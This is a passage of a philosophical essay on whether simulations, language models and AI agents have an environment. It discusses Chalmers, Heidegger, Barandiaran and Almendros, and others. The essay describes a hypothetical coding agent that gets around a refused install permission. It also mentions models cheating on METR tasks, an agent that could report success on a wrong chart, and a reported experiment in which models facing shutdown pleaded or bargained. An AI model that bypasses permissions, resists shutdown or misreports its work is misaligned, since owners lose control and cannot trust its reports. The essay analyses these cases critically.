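A represented world thus opposes an agent only where its maker put an obstacle or the data include one. Such obstacles can still be real, according to the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2017) and the book *Reality+* (2022), he argues that virtual objects are digital objects, patterns of activity in a computer. They affect one another and the people who use them, and they don't depend on what anyone believes about them. He accepts that a virtual kitten is not a kitten, but holds that a virtual calculator really calculates. He also argues that if we found out we had always lived in a simulation, there would still be tables, and we would have learned that they consist of bits.

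A simulated obstacle seems more like the calculator than the kitten, because whether something is an obstacle depends on what it does to someone trying to get past it. Beer's glider exists only on a simulated grid, yet a badly placed cell can really break it up.

If Chalmers is right, the controller in the imagined Doom was not deceived about the world it trained in. Moving in a certain way does put out fireballs there, just as boxes carry their riders along in the hide-and-seek simulator. We call these things errors because we compare the imagined game with Doom and the simulator with a real room, but a simulation considered by itself has no errors.

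The controller failed in Doom, which is itself a program. The experiment compared a hand-written simulation with a learned model of it, and the hand-written simulation stood in for the real world. The 2018 result therefore shows that practising on a representation of a world can leave an agent unprepared for the world itself, whether or not that world is physical. It doesn't show that simulated worlds fail to oppose agents.

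Tests in the physical world can have loopholes too. Dharna and colleagues retell how Bird and Layzell, in 2002, used an evolutionary search to configure a real circuit to produce a steady 25-kilohertz signal without the capacitors engineers would normally use. One circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals looked steady enough during the test, which lasted only two milliseconds.

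But unlike a simulation, the physical world always seems to contain more than anyone has described, so an agent can run into something that neither it nor its designer had any idea of. In this case, nobody had put the radio signals into the experiment or thought of the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. Agents in a simulator can surprise the programmers with consequences of the rules, but a radio wave won't reach them unless the rules include radio waves. A learned model can contain things nobody noticed in the recordings, but hardly anything that left no trace in them.

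### A body in a simulated world

An agent can meet real obstacles only if it can move among them and be blocked by them. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, has argued that a virtual body can give an agent much of this ability. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (2020), he, Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Lucy Cheke trace human common sense to abilities that many animals share, such as understanding that objects persist and block the way. They propose that agents could acquire these abilities in three-dimensional simulations, where researchers could test them the way psychologists test animals.

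In a well-known animal test, food lies behind a transparent barrier, so the animal has to turn away from the food it wants in order to reach it. A simulated barrier can set an agent the same problem. SHRDLU was given its blocks as a list of facts, but this agent has only images and its own failed attempts to get through. It may learn from these that it can see through some things that block its way. Using a physical barrier instead would not settle whether the agent wants the food.

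In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan also connects our readiness to treat something as conscious with encounters in which we and it deal with the same things, and he allows that these encounters could take place in a virtual world. This emphasis on sharing a world would be a poor reason to exclude learned worlds, because people can enter those too. The online version of *World Models*, for example, let readers dodge the model's generated fireballs themselves.

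People can pause a simulation, reset it or rewrite its rules, as the hide-and-seek researchers did, but the agents inside couldn't do any of this. Similarly, a locked door still confines a prisoner even if a guard can open it. If what matters is whether an agent runs into limits that it did not set and cannot lift, then simulated and physical worlds differ in richness rather than in kind, though that difference matters a great deal in practice. A world and a model of it do differ in kind, because only the model can be wrong about what would stop the agent.

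A simulated robot vacuum cleaner could run into a simulated chair leg just as a physical robot of the same design runs into a wooden one. If the wooden leg doesn't matter to the physical robot, replacing the simulated leg with a wooden one wouldn't make the leg matter to the simulated robot.

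## Do today's language models and AI agents have an environment?

If any machine of 2026 has an environment, an agent built on a language model is a good candidate. It seldom deals with physical objects or simulations of them, and works mostly with files, programs and web pages. These are real too, so if the agent deletes the only copy of a photograph, the photograph is gone. The agent can also draw on much of what people have written about what things are for.

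People who argue about whether today's language models and AI agents have an environment are often talking about different systems. Some mean the bare model, the trained network that only calculates probabilities for text. Others mean the running agent, which is the model together with the program that carries out its commands, or the agent together with the people who use it. An argument that is correct for the bare model can therefore be wrong for the running agent.

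### From the next word to a working agent

A language model takes in text and gives every word, or piece of a word, a probability of coming next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. Repeating this produces a sentence or a whole report.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain how a language model is trained using the sentence "Elephants don't play chess". The network's numbers are random at first, so after "Elephants don't play" it might favour "purple". Training compares the network's probabilities with the word that came next in the text. A common measure of the error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that word. The error is 6.9 if "chess" had a probability of 0.001, and 0.69 if it had a probability of 0.5. An algorithm changes each number slightly to reduce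 the error, then repeats this with more text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of these numbers and trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Developers then train a model further, for instance to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly.

A language model's weights stay fixed after training. The model carries nothing over from one word to the next that it couldn't work out again from the text so far. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves for himself.

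Engineers turn a model into an agent by putting another program around it, which gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. When the model writes a command in an agreed form, the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the program stops it. The program can also have the model make a plan, criticise its own work, keep notes or hand out parts of the task to other agents. The model still only produces text, but because the program carries out some of that text as commands, what the model writes can now have effects such as deleting a file from a disk.

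Barandiaran and Almendros warn that mistakes can build up when nobody checks each step. In their example, an agent gets 98 per cent of a cake recipe right but still ends up with a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge instead of the oven. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent will succeed in only 13 per cent of its runs. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it will succeed in 82 per cent. An agent that works alone for long therefore needs feedback that reveals its mistakes.

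METR estimates the length of task that such agents can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its latest estimate is still the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 11.3 hours, which depends heavily on how one counts attempts in which the model cheats.

### A missing library, a refused permission and a failing test

Suppose a programmer, before going to bed, asks an agent to write a program that reads her swimming club's attendance spreadsheets and draws a chart for each month. The agent writes the program and runs it, but it stops at once because it needs a library (ready-made code) that the computer doesn't have. The agent tries to install the library for the whole computer, but the operating system blocks this because the programmer's account lacks permission to change the folder where the library would go. So the agent puts a copy in the project's own folder.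 The program now runs but fails a test the programmer wrote, because it finds 398 visits in March and she had counted 412. The agent opens the March spreadsheet, finds that someone typed some of the dates as text, and changes the program to count those rows too.

In section 16 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger says that people normally use equipment without thinking about it, but notice it when it is missing, unusable or in the way. A carpenter reaches for his hammer and it isn't there, or its head comes off, or someone has left a heap of planks on his bench. He then notices what the hammer was for, and with it the nails, the door and the customer waiting for the door.

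Each of these has a counterpart in the coding run. The library was missing, the refused permission was in the way, and the agent's own program turned out to be unusable. The carpenter can feel the head of the hammer wobble, but a program that miscounts runs as smoothly as one that counts correctly, so this breakdown came to light only because the programmer had written a test for it. Without the test, the agent might well have delivered the wrong chart and reported success.

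This case has much of what the blocked wheel of the robot vacuum cleaner lacked. The agent had a goal, at least in the functional sense, and the missing library was an obstacle because of that goal. If the club had kept its records in plain text files, the missing library would not have mattered, just as the chair leg doesn't matter when the charger is on the near side of it. The agent also changed its plan each time, and it could have explained clearly how the library was connected with the spreadsheets, the totals, the chart and the club's committee. It represents at least part of a world in Heidegger's sense.

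The refused permission is more complicated, because it may reflect somebody's decision. A new employee who finds a cupboard locked may wonder whether he is supposed to have the key. The agent's detour was harmless if the rule only protects a shared folder, but not if the programmer's employer owns the computer and wants no new software on it. To respond well, the agent has to treat the refusal as part of a workplace with owners and reasons, and not merely find a way around it. Agents can often write sensibly about such things too, but they may not act on what they write.

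The dispute is about whether any of this matters to the agent. Suppose the programmer's laptop breaks just after the refusal and she never resumes the run. The club doesn't get its chart and the agent's record stops there, but it is hard to say how the agent would be worse off. By contrast, the carpenter might be annoyed or relieved if someone sent him home at the same point.

### Is the agent the source of what it does?

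Barandiaran and Almendros test language models against the conditions for agency that Barandiaran had helped draw up. They conclude that the models don't meet the conditions on individuality and norms, and only partly meet the condition of being the source of their own activity.

They acknowledge that a representational theory would make it hard to deny that models are agents. A person who reads that it will rain infers that she should take an umbrella, and a model can make the same inference. The model can't see the rain, but that is no great objection, because the person hasn't seen it either. But they think the theory sets too low a standard, because not everything a system outputs is an action. For example, someone acts when she reaches for a bicycle, but not when the wind pushes her towards it.

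Barandiaran and Almendros think a bare model is more like the person in the wind. A prompt sets it going, and it then rolls downhill towards the next word. They concede that memory, planning and tools change this to some extent, because the system can then reshape the landscape it rolls through. In the swimming-club run, the programmer wrote one instruction, and almost everything the agent read after that was the result of its own commands. It opened the March spreadsheet because the total was wrong, and what it found there determined what it did next. Barandiaran and Almendros also object that even models that process images lack a loop in which their actions change their next input. A coding agent has such a loop, though it runs through files instead of limbs. Tools therefore make a difference on both points.

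The argument about norms still applies in part. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it, although it can often find the mistake when asked. In the coding run, the failed test prompted the agent while the programmer was asleep. The test is still a prompt from outside, but people also find out from outside that they have miscounted. A harder objection to answer is that nothing about the agent itself makes 412 the right number to aim for. The programmer wanted an accurate chart, but drawing one leaves the agent neither better nor worse off.

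Tools help least in identifying which thing is the individual. It could be the file of the network's weights, the chips, or the record of the run. The chips could run a different program just as well. Someone could copy the record just after the refusal and continue it on two computers, and one agent might then install the library in the project folder while the other gives up. Nothing in the run determines which agent is the original, and neither agent does anything to keep itself in existence.

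Barandiaran and Almendros hold that people are also individuals in another way, as a mesh of habits that lead them to act in ways that strengthen those habits. An agent with a memory can do something similar. For example, it might make a note to install libraries in the project folder, follow the note on its next task, find that this works and keep the note. But a habit fades without practice, while the note stays on the disk even if the agent never follows it again. An engineer could make unused notes expire, but this would be an added penalty, like the device that melts a robot's circuits.

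Barandiaran and Almendros call a chatbot a "library-that-talks", and say it is better to think of such systems as collective intelligence without agency than as agency without intelligence. They don't rule out new forms of digital agency in the future.

### Hallucination as a lack of world

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* argues that this happens because the models have no world. A transformer relates words only to other words, so its network of meanings is "flat". People's understanding also depends on their sense of time, their moods and what they care about, which rule out many things that would sound right. A model has none of these and has to keep producing text, so it continues fluently where a person would stop. If asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, it may explain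 the influence, although Aristotle lived about 1,900 years earlier. The same model often gives the right dates if asked only when the two men lived.

The paper illustrates this with seven answers from GPT-4, each matched to part of Heidegger's account of human existence. In one example, the prompt placed a flashlight in the drawer and the batteries on the shelf, but GPT-4's answer placed the flashlight on the shelf. According to the paper, leading models are now less likely to make the mistake about Galileo because of "scaffolding", such as further training and looking up facts, which hides the flatness without removing it.

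The test is lopsided because every hallucination counts as evidence that a model has no world, but a correct answer never counts as evidence that it has one. People have a world and still get dates wrong. A model that must produce text also doesn't have to invent an answer, since it can write "I don't know", and the paper itself recommends training that rewards models for withholding an answer. Heidegger held that even being wrong about something is a way of being in the world. If he was right, a model without a world couldn't be wrong about Galileo and could only produce sentences that are false for the people who read them.

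The argument also changes once the system acts. According to the paper, tools supply missing facts or filter a model's output after it is written. This fits a chatbot that checks a finished answer against an encyclopedia. In the coding run, however, the error message about the missing library arrived before the agent wrote its next line, so the most coherent way to continue was to take the error into account. When an agent can check what it writes, a drive towards coherence can make it more accurate. That drive helps much less with finding the right tone for a letter of condolence, because no program can test tone.

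The paper also reports an experiment in which twelve models received a message saying they were about to be shut down. Each model had ten trials in each of three conditions. When the message followed an invented history of earlier reasoning, ten of the twelve used more self-preservation language, such as pleading or bargaining. A reminder that they had no self or goals reduced such language in most models. The paper explains the pleas as echoes of what people have written about survival. This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to infer frustration when an agent calls a refused permission "frustrating". But if a model's words about itself depend so much on the prompt, its denials are poor evidence too.

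### A worker with infinite lives

Shakeri calls the machine "worldless", the word Heidegger used for stones in his lectures of 1929–30. He offers this as an interpretation that may help engineers reflect on their work, and doesn't claim that a network's operations are literally the structures Heidegger described in people. He argues that people care about what they do because they will die and so can't do everything. For an agent in reinforcement learning, "death" is only the end of an episode, after which the agent starts again.

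The formulas of reinforcement learning multiply each later reward by a further factor γ, which is less than 1. An agent that receives one point at every step for ever therefore has an expected total of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points if γ is 0.99. Shakeri points out that engineers use γ to keep the sum finite, not to represent mortality, though the formulas may seem to allow for a limited life. The agent has "infinite lives", so in his view it has no stake in any of them, and it can't ask whether it should be pursuing its goal at all. He gives the example of a hospital program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients and so succeeds by its own measure.

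Shakeri's examples, which also include a policing program that maximises arrests, are systems that pursue one number. A language-model agent is different in this respect, because it could object if someone asked it to write the hospital program. Shakeri could reply that the objection also comes from training, since developers fit models to the average preferences of the people who rate their answers. He may be right, but this doesn't settle whether the objection is the agent's own, just as parents rewarding a child for honesty doesn't settle whether the honesty is the child's own.

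Shakeri also denies that a model uses tools as people do. A carpenter who is hammering attends to the door and hardly notices the hammer, whereas attention in a transformer treats every word as an object with measurable properties. That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the carpenter is better compared with the whole agent, since nerve cells don't use hammers either. In the coding run, the agent named the library in one line and went straight on to the spreadsheets. It turned to the library itself only when the library was missing. By that standard, its use of tools looks quite like the carpenter's, though nobody has shown that the agent has any experience of being absorbed in the spreadsheets.

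Tools do not change the point about mortality. A run can exceed its budget or run out of room for text, but another can start from the same place. How much this matters depends on whether only mortal beings can care about anything, a claim for which Shakeri relies on Heidegger. That claim faces the same difficulty as the enactive argument, since a creature that could not die could presumably still be hurt.

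### Does language supply a world?

The blog post *Being-in-the-World-Model* by millermanschool argues that language models are closer to having a world than the systems engineers call world models, because those systems simulate things and how they move, whereas language articulates the world in which things make sense. The post observes that models reason differently when a prompt conveys stress or urgency, and asks whether this is something like a mood. It concedes that models mostly produce what Heidegger called idle talk.

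A simulation of a falling hammer leaves out what hammers are for, while a language is full of such information. This shows that the language contains a world, but it doesn't show that the model is in that world, since a public library contains the same language. The concession about idle talk doesn't show this either, because for Heidegger only people fall into idle talk, when they repeat what everyone says about a world they already share.

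The media theorist Shane Denson gives a different argument, based on the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that we can recognise something as language only if we can understand some of it. According to Denson, if we accept what models produce as language, we have to accept that it refers to the same world as ours. Even when we say that a model has hallucinated, we assume that its output was about something we could check. Durt and Krämer, in their *Introduction* to the journal issue in which the debate appeared, summarise Denson as denying that AI produces secluded worlds of its own.

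He was responding to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who thinks that a model builds a "world within". This world consists of the model's representations and the relations between them, and it is coherent without referring to anything outside. Her reply, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, argues that a hallucination is an error only for people. The model has combined words in a way that is coherent with its own representations, so by that standard it has made no error. People and models exchange text without necessarily exchanging its meaning. Fazi compares models to visitors from another planet, with a world of their own. We could build a shared world with them, but there would then be three worlds: theirs, ours and the shared one.

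Fazi's account works fairly well for a bare model. Suppose a model recommends a library with a plausible name that doesn't exist. If the text ends there, only a reader can find the mistake. But if a running agent tries to install that library, the installer finds nothing under that name, and the agent has to try something else, even if no person is watching. The name was coherent with the agent's representations, but that wasn't enough for its next step to succeed. Denson is right that the text is tied to the world that people also live in, although here the installer provides the tie, rather than a person recognising the text as language.

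According to Durt and Krämer's summary, Christoph Durt argues that models transform "co-text", the numerical relations between pieces of text, and have no access to the context of situations and experience in which people use language. An error message from the installer is one more piece of text, so in a sense the running agent still has only co-text. But the message's contents depend on which libraries exist, so the agent has some access to its situation, though none of this is lived experience.

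Even if every model had a "world within", it would not be an environment. Fazi says that its unity is that of a structure and not of a self, and she leaves open whether models can grasp meaning. The model's map of how words are related may be as rich as she thinks without anything on it being good or bad for the model.

### Whose obstacle is it?

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (2025), the philosopher Jörg Noller considers language models together with their users and argues that the models extend the human lifeworld, Husserl's term for the everyday world of purposes in which people live. He calls the models "linguistic enactors" because they respond in language and so take part in how people make sense of things, though they have no body that moves and senses. He doesn't credit them with intentions or autonomy of their own. Their output has meaning within the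 practices of the people who use them, and it changes those practices.

Barandiaran and Almendros describe a close form of this. When a model keeps suggesting the next words as a person writes, the finished sentence can feel like her own although she didn't quite write it. They call such mixed cases "midtended" agency, which lies between an intention in the writer's head and a tool outside it.

On this view, the missing library was an obstacle to the programmer, although she was asleep and may never hear of it, just as a fallen tree can block the way of a family still at home packing the car. This explains how there could be an obstacle in the full sense during the run even if nothing matters to the agent. But purposes other than the programmer's may also be involved. Noller cites the concern that companies build their own economic interests into digital tools, so an agent might favour its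 maker's paid service over a free library that would have worked.

Users also contribute to the impression that there is someone at work. *Noosemia* uses its title word for the tendency to attribute a mind to a system because of how well it uses language. The paper draws on personal experiences and doesn't measure the effect. A programmer who reads that the agent "realised" the dates were wrong may be reading a realisation into the text. Her impression is weak evidence that the agent has a mind, but explaining the impression doesn't show that the agent lacks one.

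Noller prefers to ask what people and machines do together, rather than what the machine has by itself. That is reasonable for someone interested in responsibility, but it leaves open whether the agent has an environment of its own. Suppose the club's committee votes that night to dissolve the club, and nobody wants the chart any more. The missing library is no longer an obstacle for the people, but the agent hasn't been told about the vote and still works around it. If the obstacle depended on the people's purposes, it disappeared when they stopped wanting the chart. On the representational position, it is still there, because the agent still represents the chart as its goal and the library as something it needs.
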